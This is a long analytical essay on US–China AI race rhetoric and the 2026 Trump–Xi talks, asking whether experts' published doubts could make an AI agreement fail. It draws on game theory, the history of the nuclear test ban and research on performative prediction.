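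The Paris Agreement on climate change soon ran into the problem of successors that Jervis described. In June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave it. Americans who had doubted their own country's promise had good grounds. Trump had promised to leave during his campaign, so the decision can be explained without any misunderstanding of Chinese opinion.

### Talk of an AI race

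In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as officials and journalists were already doing. They distinguished the risks of this rhetoric from the risks of an actual race, such as developers neglecting safety to move faster. The rhetoric can help to create a race if it leads each side to believe that the other is competing for dominance and will not cooperate. They also recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious national goals and competition between companies for scarce researchers. This makes it difficult to test whether the rhetoric contributes to a race, because a real race would also produce such rhetoric.

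In the late 1950s, American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Some official estimates projected that it would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, American intelligence concluded that it had only 10 to 25 launchers, and even that estimate was too high. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built more than that in the following years. The mistaken belief in a race probably helped to start a faster one, but the Soviet Union had encouraged that belief by boasting about its missiles, and its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave it another reason to build more.

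Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) makes a similar case about AI. It reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies used the supposed race to argue for military contracts and against regulation, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The article argues that China's plans, meanwhile, focused on spreading AI through its economy.

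The article's best evidence that talk of a race affects the other side is an anecdote. The American government's 2025 AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared this kind of effect, but one remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed. The article is also not an independent test, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

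Role-playing simulations offer some further support. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants act for companies and governments. Powerful players were easily tempted to see AI as a race and neglect shared dangers. The best results came when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years and eventually agreed on treaties with strict verification. However, no players were randomly assigned to hear race talk, so the games show how racing develops but not how much the talk contributes to it.

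GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 survey report from researchers at Oxford, describes a controlled experiment in which different messages about an AI arms race with China had little effect on Americans' policy views. One message quoted a security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk's warning that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third combined the same danger with Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

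Neither the nationalist message nor Hawking's made much difference to either answer. Musk's warning reportedly reduced support for military investment by 27%, which suggests that talk of a dangerous race can also make people less willing to take part in it. Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperation and military investment. The correlation between support for the two was only −0.05, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

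GovAI's survey experiment could not have detected any harm done by the first mention of an AI arms race, because every respondent was told, before reading anything else, that leading analysts believed one was beginning. The experiment therefore compared people who had heard about a race with people who had heard about it and then read more. By 2018, many respondents had probably heard the idea already, and officials in Washington and Beijing certainly had.

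## What governments and experts expected of an AI agreement in 2026

Officials in Washington and Beijing had been hearing about an AI race for years before their leaders discussed it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their agreements and refusals are the best available evidence on premise 2, the claim that the two governments' confidence in each other is close to the level at which they would switch to racing.

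### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to plans for further talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeated a Reuters report that officials would soon hold the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out US export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

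Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), most of which also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

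The two lists agree in substance on AI. Both countries will exchange views on risks and benefits in a new dialogue and send messages about incidents through a separate channel. The White House announced that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list uses "AI" and does not mention the change. Neither list limits what either country may build or provides for inspections.

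The US and Chinese governments did not explain what counts as an incident. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) noted that the American text doesn't define the term. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. If one government reports nothing, the other will not know whether nothing has gone wrong or whether there was an accident that the first government decided not to count as an incident.

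In New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue in more detail. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings but said "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected.

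Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. According to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control.

The next day, Bessent was more specific on American television. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first is a simple rule of the kind Schelling thought enemies could keep without negotiating. The second is looser, because each government can decide for itself which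 actions are major.

No written statement from the talks contained this understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention weapons. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

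It is unclear whether the new dialogue held the session that both governments had promised for November. Defence officials did meet that month, in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. On 1 December, a few days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States sought "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). In September, Beijing had announced a memorandum on preventing military accidents. The article reports that progress on it has been slow, and attributes the delay to disagreement inside the American administration rather than distrust of China.

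### What each government said about slowing down

The day after the state visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He argued that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress for that reason, and that a country in the lead should not open up its work to the other side.

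Taken at face value, this is deadlock, because Trump preferred a race that the United States is winning to a joint slowdown. His argument did not rest on fear that China would cheat, so a guarantee of Chinese restraint would not answer it.

Bessent gave different reasons. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November he argued that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. All three statements concern the harm of falling behind a rival that races, which corresponds to a low value of S. A government with that worry could be in an assurance game, and might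 hold back if it were sure that China would too.

But Bessent also said "We must stay ahead", a goal that Chinese restraint alone would not meet. Grieco described this concern with relative gains. If strong enough, it can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken a similar position to Trump's in September, when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After the summit, Trump sounded more accommodating. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes"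 and would work on them together, provided the rules did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

These remarks are consistent if Trump thinks the prize for winning is enormous and the danger of losing control is small. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with those beliefs would both race. In the same model, though, a large lead can be a reason to pause. Trump drew the opposite conclusion because he expected an agreement to make the United States lose its lead.

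Suppose the leader in a winner-takes-all contest has an 88% chance of winning and thinks that losing control of AI would be as bad as winning safely would be good. By their formula, it would prefer a mutual race to an agreement only if the agreement cut its chance of winning to below about 60%. An agreement that slowed both countries equally and preserved the gap between them would keep the leader's chance well above that level. So Trump may object only to an agreement that lets China catch up, although he has not said that he would accept one that preserves the gap.

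At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that candid dialogue could "build up mutual trust", according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He compared healthy economic competition to a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* also reports his view that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

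None of this is an offer to slow down. China is in second place and would gain if the United States held back or shared its technology, so it has reason to call for cooperation whether it plans to comply or to use the time to catch up. This is Aumann's objection to promises. A halt that kept every country where it stood would also be bad for China, because it would make the American lead permanent. American officials can therefore learn little about China's payoffs from Xi's speeches, and China's objections to the chip rules show only that it does not want to be slowed down alone.

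Trump took China's interest in safety as a sign that China was losing and wanted to stop the winner. Chinese state media and commentators had made a similar inference in July. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more American controls to follow. Dean Acheson had reasoned the same way in 1949, when he treated a Soviet objection to NATO as a sign of guilt. If each side regards a proposal for restraint as a trick by the losing side, neither can show good faith by proposing it.

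The Chinese commentators do not speak for the Politburo, but if the leaders on both sides share this optimism, they could reject an agreement because each expects to win. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing it is worth nothing, and an agreement would give each country 5. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 6 from the race and turns the agreement down, though they cannot both be right. Reassuring each government about its rival would not end this deadlock, because it comes from each government's confidence in itself. Better information about who was ahead might end it, as might evidence that a race would do each country more than 1 point of damage.

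A public offer to hold back under inspection if the other side did the same would distinguish a frightened government from an unwilling one. Neither government made such an offer in the September lists, and Trump's and Xi's remarks in November did not amount to one. A government might hide its willingness for bargaining reasons, so the silence doesn't prove that both governments are unwilling. But until one of them makes the offer, outsiders can't tell whether any amount of confidence in the other side would be enough, or how much would be needed.

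### Where confidence could decide

Premise 2 therefore looks false for the United States in the case of a general slowdown, given how its president described the country's interests in 2026. It is more plausible for the narrower issues on which the two governments agreed.

The incident channel requires the least confidence that the other side will cooperate. A government that reports its accidents while its rival hides its own gives away some embarrassing information and may help the rival's engineers a little, but it can stop reporting at any time. Because the potential loss is small, each government could keep using the channel even with considerable doubts about the other.

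The understanding on military AI depends much more on what each side expects of the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on its recommendations. A commander who waits for human approval loses time, which matters most if the enemy isn't waiting. This creates an assurance game, in which each side has a reason to keep humans in charge if it expects the other to, and a reason to stop if it doesn't.

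The understanding does not lower the threshold either. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it. The two governments have no agreed text, no monitoring and no shared list of major actions, so each can rely only on its expectation of what the other would do in a war. If pessimism can undo any part of what Trump and Xi discussed in 2026, it is most likely to undo this understanding.

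Confidence between the two leaders also does not guarantee confidence between their governments. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be trouble while the two of them were running things. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which reports the remark, points out that Trump has two years left in office. It also quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing attributes the latest chip restrictions to divided American officials and sees Trump as its best hope of stopping them. If she is right, China could trust Trump completely and still doubt that American policy would hold.

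American interests could also change. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. She was only one member, and the president held nearly the opposite position. But if her view prevailed in Washington, the United States might want mutual restraint, and its confidence in China would then matter for a general slowdown too.

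### What the experts doubted

Experts who thought an agreement unlikely had different reasons. Some doubted that governments wanted restraint. Others doubted that anyone could check compliance, that governments would act in time, or that governments would keep their word. Only the last doubt is directly about trust, the subject of the argument about self-fulfilling expectations.

The most common doubts were about whether countries had an interest in an agreement. In March, Chatham House judged coordination "close to impossible" because of the political economy of AI, and the chapter that found the United States had no incentive to constrain its industry made the same point about one country. Later events that year mostly confirmed this, at least for the overall pace of development. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest of the year but thought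 it would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* said of the May summit that the two countries had set up a board to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", and so had left AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room". The September dialogue did cover AI, but Bessent's proposal for an alert system still left out the chip controls. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* after the May summit saw only "uncertain promise" in the new consultation channels.

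The concern about verification came up mainly over military AI, where there was no written rule to check compliance against. It differs from Chatham House's complaint because someone can raise it while believing that both governments sincerely want the rule. Negotiators could at least partly address it by writing the rule down.

Liao's main worry was that an agreement would come too late. He agreed with the two presidents about human control, but he predicted that AI mistakes would keep killing people until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or widen a war.

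Chinese commentators more often expressed doubts about trust, and these concerned American conduct more than American promises. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new chip rules. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful. He thought Trump's approach to China had survived his party's losses in the midterm elections, and that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Both men were speaking to a state newspaper, so their remarks are limited evidence of Chinese opinion.

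Other experts expected more. Fudan University (2026) judged after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". Analysts consulted by CBS News in September saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. These experts were hopeful about dialogue and managing risk, so they don't contradict Chatham House, which was pessimistic about a much harder goal.

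Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* challenges the pessimists by asking what the difficulty consists of. For a general slowdown in 2026, the observable difficulty was that the American president did not want one. That is a serious obstacle, but it differs from the usual picture, in which two governments want to stop but are afraid to. It also depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is, which evidence could change. Grace's question is useful because inspections and reassurance would help if the obstacle is fear, while persuasion about the risks would help if it is not.

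Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps to give safety research time to catch up: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match it. This is a small example of one competitor following another's lead, but accepting outside evaluators hurts a company far less than falling behind would, and the second and third steps depend on others' restraint. Two weeks after the essay was published, Trump ruled out putting brakes on AI.

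### Forecasts and surveys

No one appears to have published a numerical forecast of the chance of a US–China agreement to restrain advanced AI, or to have surveyed the American public, the Chinese public or officials in either country on whether the other side would keep one. The closest evidence comes from GovAI, which asked Americans what their own country should do about military AI, and from Mildenberger and Tingley, who asked what people expected of a climate agreement.

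Premise 2 depends on how likely each government thinks its rival is to show restraint, and those estimates are missing. With the payoffs used earlier, a government restrains itself if it puts that chance above 0.43. More pessimism from experts could hardly make the two governments race harder if their officials already put the chance at 0.10, but if they put it at 0.50, it could push their estimates below the threshold and lead them to race. Trump, Xi and Bessent's public statements don't show which figure is closer to what officials believe.

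A useful survey of officials would have to ask three questions. The first is whether their own government should hold back if it were certain that the other would. If they answer no, their other answers hardly matter. The second is how likely the other government is to hold back, and the third is how likely the other government thinks theirs is to do so. In the climate surveys, even congressional staff misjudged the views of the voters they work for, which suggests that officials' answers to the third question could be badly wrong. All three questions would also have to name a particular agreement, since an official might expect China to report an accident but cheat on a ban.

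## Whether expert doubts could tip an AI agreement into failure

Premises 3 and 4 concern what a published doubt would change, which we can examine without knowing how much confidence officials have in each other. A doubt can affect an agreement only if it makes somebody in a government act differently. An official who reads it might learn something about inspections, think worse of the other government, stop preparing for a treaty, or stop proposing one for fear of looking naive.

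### New facts about inspections

Cold War negotiations over nuclear testing show how doubts about inspections can change a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. American policy was to sign only if an effective control system policed the ban, according to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. In March 1959, Albert Latter and three co-authors published a RAND report explaining how a country could conceal an underground test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity. The cavity would muffle the shock, and inspectors might then mistake the explosion for a small earthquake or miss it altogether.

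Kai-Henrik Barth recounts in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* that the two superpowers could not agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground explosions. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The ban therefore covered roughly the tests that experts thought they could detect, which is good evidence that their doubts about detecting the others influenced the outcome.

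The same doubts also led to better inspections. The American government paid for VELA UNIFORM, a large research programme on detecting and identifying underground explosions, which helped to turn seismology into a modern science. Premise 4 assumes that no benefit of this kind makes up for the harm. The doubts helped to prevent a complete ban, but they also led to a partial ban and produced much of the science that a complete ban would need.

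Better detection did not quickly lead to a complete test ban. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that senior Pentagon officials strongly opposed a ban during the Nixon years, insisting that national security required testing. Under President Carter, the Pentagon's doubts and Cold War tensions stalled new talks. Officials who simply wanted to keep testing were in deadlock, so better seismometers could not change their minds. If resistance to a treaty continues after inspections improve, inspections were probably not the only obstacle.

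The equivalent for AI would be a study showing how to hide a large training run. In the earlier two-country example, inspectors who caught 80% of violations lowered the confidence threshold to 0.09. If such a study convinced both governments that inspectors would catch only 10%, the threshold would rise to 0.39, and a government whose confidence was 0.35 would switch from restraint to racing.

### A lower opinion of the other government

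Doubts about a rival's intentions lower confidence directly. An American official might put the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.50 and then hear an expert predict that China will race. If such experts are right 60% of the time, the official's estimate should fall to 0.40, just below the original threshold of 0.43. An expert who was right 58% of the time would still bring it below the threshold. If the official had started at 0.70, the expert would have to be right about 76% of the time to do the same. These figures assume that the expert knows something the official doesn't.

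To show that a doubt had worked this way, a historian would need an intelligence assessment or meeting minutes in which officials expected less of the rival and cited the expert's work as a reason. Even that could mislead, because officials also quote experts who support what they already think. Governments usually keep such papers secret for decades, and no example concerning AI appears to be public. The Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference who complained about American talk of an AI race described a similar effect, but was reacting to an official American plan, not to outside experts.

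### Less time and money for preparation

Doubts can also lead ministers to give up on a treaty, as Merton's student did before his examination. Ministers who give up on a treaty may then refuse to pay for the lawyers, technical studies and trained inspectors it needs.

In an invented example, the chance of a political opening for an AI treaty in the next five years is 20%. Governments with a finished draft and tested inspection methods would reach agreement in half of such openings, and unprepared governments in a tenth of them. Preparation therefore raises the chance of a treaty from 2% to 10%. An expert who predicts failure with 90% confidence is correct if the preparation goes ahead. If ministers hear the forecast and cancel the preparation, the chance of failure rises to 98%, and the expert seems to have been too cautious.

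Evidence for this would be a fall in budgets or staff after pessimistic advice, with no change in policy to explain it. No published study seems to have looked for such a fall. Some preparation has gone ahead despite the doubts. Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, but they work for an organisation devoted to catastrophic risks from AI, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry with many other priorities would respond. Leaders' own views could also explain a lack of preparation. After Trump ruled out putting brakes on AI, an American official could have concluded without expert advice that drafting a slowdown treaty was a poor use of time.

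### Proposals that stop being respectable

Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt to AGI development, report that many AI safety researchers, investors, politicians and others told them a halt would be good but was infeasible. These people therefore argued publicly for weaker measures, so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe say they then heard many times that their own position was a minority one.

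If this account is right, supporters of a halt are in an assurance game with each other. Speaking out is hard for the first few and easy once many have done so. Each supporter who stays quiet makes support look weaker, which gives the next one a reason to stay quiet too. A halt could then seem politically impossible even if most people involved privately wanted it.

Readers of the post raised two relevant objections. One pointed out that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest, since someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may reasonably campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at AI companies and funding organisations really believed that all progress towards AGI should stop. If they didn't, they weren't hiding that belief by staying silent. Leahy and Gabe describe private conversations but give no count, so they cannot settle this question. An anonymous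 survey could settle it by comparing people's private opinions with their public statements.

### What known silence costs

Experts might also hide their doubts to protect an agreement. This can raise a government's confidence as long as the government doesn't know they are doing it. If it finds out, their optimistic statements lose much of their value.

Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be workable or unworkable, and experts judge it correctly 80% of the time. If they all say what they think, an optimistic statement raises a government's confidence that the agreement is workable from 50% to 80%, and a pessimistic one lowers it to 20%.

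Now let half of the pessimists claim to be optimistic, and let the government know that this happens:

- If the agreement is workable, 90% of experts sound optimistic (the 80% who are, and half of the other 20%).
- If it is unworkable, 60% sound optimistic (the 20% who are, and half of the other 80%).
- An optimistic statement therefore raises confidence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

A pessimistic statement still lowers confidence to 0.2, because nobody is faking pessimism. But it would take four independent optimistic statements to reassure the government as much as one candid one would have. If the government's confidence threshold were 0.64, as in the earlier example where it cared somewhat about relative gains, one candid optimist would persuade it, but one whose candor it doubted would not.

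An expert's silence can also be informative. Suppose that 40% of experts have no occasion to comment, whatever they think, and that half of the remaining pessimists keep quiet on purpose. A government that knows this and hears nothing from an expert should lower its confidence from 0.5 to about 0.42. That is slightly below the threshold of 0.43, so silence alone could tip a government already close to racing into doing so.

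If the government never learned about the concealment, it would still give optimistic statements their full value of 0.8. But it would hear them for 60% of unworkable agreements instead of 20%, so it would be much more likely to rely on an agreement that was going to fail. The concealment is also hard to keep secret when many people take part, as Leahy and Gabe's post itself illustrates.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

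If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, it isn't obvious that anyone can publish a correct one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in work on election forecasts, replied that a correct public forecast can exist.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. Let x be the announced chance of cooperation and f(x) the actual chance after the governments hear the announcement. A forecast stays true if f(x) = x.

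1. Draw a square with x along the bottom and f(x) up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal.
2. The curve for f starts on the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal.
3. It ends on the right edge, where it cannot be above the diagonal.
4. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once. A forecaster who announces the value at that point will be correct.

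The proof does not show that there is only one such point. For example, the invented curve f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ describes governments that respond weakly to forecasts near 0 or 1 and strongly to forecasts in the middle.

| Announced chance of cooperation | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 |

Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent. A forecaster who announces a 0.45 chance of cooperation produces a chance of about 0.43, so her forecast was slightly too optimistic. If she announces the new figure instead, the chance falls to 0.39, and further honest corrections take it to 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02. Had she started at 0.55, the same procedure would have taken the chance towards 1.

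Accuracy alone therefore cannot show which forecast is better. An expert who announces that cooperation is impossible will be correct, but an expert who announced that it was certain would have been correct too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare self-consistent forecasts to echo chambers, because nothing that happens later contradicts them.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecast can match the observed frequency perfectly and still be the worst available. If a forecaster announced 0.5 for each of 100 treaties that followed this curve, about 50 would succeed, as predicted, but she could not have said which ones. If she had announced 0 or 1 for each treaty instead, every forecast would have been correct.

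The curve assumes that governments respond very strongly to experts. A forecast can have this power only if, somewhere along the curve, changing the announcement by one percentage point changes the real chance by more than one point. Suppose instead that experts' forecasts counted for a fifth of the outcome and that the other causes would by themselves give an even chance, so that the resulting chance is 0.4 + 0.2f(x). An announcement of 0 would then do harm by lowering the chance of cooperation to 0.4, but the forecast would be wrong. A forecaster who kept correcting it would announce 0.4, then 0.47, then 0.49, moving back towards 0.5. With this curve, more than one forecast could be self-consistent only if experts' forecasts counted for more than two thirds of the outcome.

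Outside experts' doubts seem unlikely to make an agreement fail when both governments have their own intelligence agencies, even if officials give public statements more weight than the evidence deserves. Doubts that officials themselves share could have much more influence. In either case, a forecaster couldn't observe the real chance of success and correct her estimate, because a single treaty either succeeds or fails.

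### The limits of the 1954 result

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster must know the whole curve to find the correct forecast, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

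Palacio-Vera divides people who respond to others into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers behave like players in an assurance game and hermits like players in chicken. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, publishing a forecast can make it come true even if it would have been wrong had she kept it private. Her main difficulty is then getting people to believe her rather than knowing what will happen. His model has a very large number of people, none of whom can affect the result alone, so it fits a public debate better than a negotiation between two governments.

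Officials can make it impossible to publish a correct forecast if their response to it changes suddenly at some threshold. Imagine that they rescue a treaty whenever experts put its chance of success below one half, and neglect it otherwise. Rescue raises the chance to 0.9, and neglect lowers it to 0.3. Any forecast below one half is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who chose at random between figures could still be right on average, but that helps little with a single treaty.

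*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula in which confident predictions push the real chance of an event towards one half. Its example is an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. By that formula, if a treaty had a 10% chance of success and an expert announced 5%, the chance would rise to about 42%. The formula assumes an effect this large without evidence. For a treaty, the effect would depend on whether the forecast made supporters work harder or give up.

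### When experts want to be right

Experts care about their reputations, which can affect the forecasts they publish. Researchers often score forecasts by squared error, which rewards honesty as long as the forecast cannot influence the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can influence the event, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes.

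In a second formula from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, the real chance of an event moves part of the way towards whatever the expert announces. Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance of success and the chance moves halfway towards her announcement. If she announces 0.4, the chance stays at 0.4 and her expected squared error is 0.24. If she announces 0, the chance falls to 0.2 and her expected squared error is 0.20. She therefore gets a better score by predicting certain failure, although she doesn't believe it and her announcement halves the chance of success.

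If the treaty had a 60% chance, the same incentive would lead her to announce that success was certain. An expert who cares about accuracy therefore exaggerates the chance of whichever outcome was already more likely, which for an AI treaty in 2026 was probably failure. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two possible outcomes and the expert's influence is limited, better scoring rules can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a negotiation could produce a full treaty, a partial one or none. However, few commentators on AI receive a numerical score, and one who wanted a treaty might accept a worse reputation to help it.

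### "Never", "not verifiable" and "not yet"

Doubts about an agreement differ in what they discourage and in whether anyone can answer them.

| Doubt | What it lowers | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "They will never agree" | Confidence that the other side is willing | An offer from the other side, or a change in its politics |
| "This clause cannot be verified" | The expected chance of catching a cheat | Better inspections, or a narrower treaty |
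| "Not before a crisis" | Effort on a treaty now | A draft that is ready when the crisis comes |

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues for a version of "they will never agree". In the twentieth century, American leaders built up organisations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization, which would have much less political support in the United States today. He therefore expects the country to take little interest in AI diplomacy beyond bargaining with one country at a time, and he thinks a Chinese-led effort would very likely fail without strong American backing. The talks of autumn 2026, which involved only the two governments, are consistent with his view.

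If Leicht is right, his doubt describes a deadlock rather than causing it. But his reasons do not justify the word "never", because governments sometimes accept terms they dislike in exchange for concessions on something else. In an assurance game, predicting that the other side will never agree would do more harm than other doubts, because it lowers confidence in that side, makes preparation look pointless, and identifies no problem that negotiators could fix.

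A doubt about a particular clause may frighten governments just as much at first, but negotiators can respond to it. A hypothetical treaty might have a 60% chance of success, which falls to 40% if the doubt goes unanswered and rises to 80% if it leads to better inspections. Publishing the doubt would then lower the treaty's overall chance of success only if negotiators had less than an even chance of answering it. Keeping quiet about a real flaw also leaves it in the treaty for a cheat to find.

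Kitsch Liao's prediction about military AI was a doubt of the "not before a crisis" kind. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, criticises the related view that a pause should wait until AI reaches human level. People who hold this view think AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and could by that point help with safety research. Dickens accepts that international coordination on an immediate pause would be hard, but argues that it would be even harder once AI reaches human level.

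This doubt fulfils itself if officials take it as advice to wait, because a government that postpones all negotiation until a crisis will not have a treaty before one. But it need not discourage preparation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and negotiators settled it in Moscow in less than two weeks. They could work fast because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about the terms since 1958, and Britain and the United States had proposed a partial ban in August 1962. An AI crisis would offer the same opportunity only if governments were still able to act afterwards.

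### Evidence from surveys, experiments and a Senate vote

No survey or experiment appears to have tested directly whether experts' pessimism about an AI agreement changes support for one. Research on other subjects suggests that it could. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. However, disagreement about whether a problem is serious is different from pessimism about solving it, since a person could be certain both that AI is dangerous and that no treaty will work.

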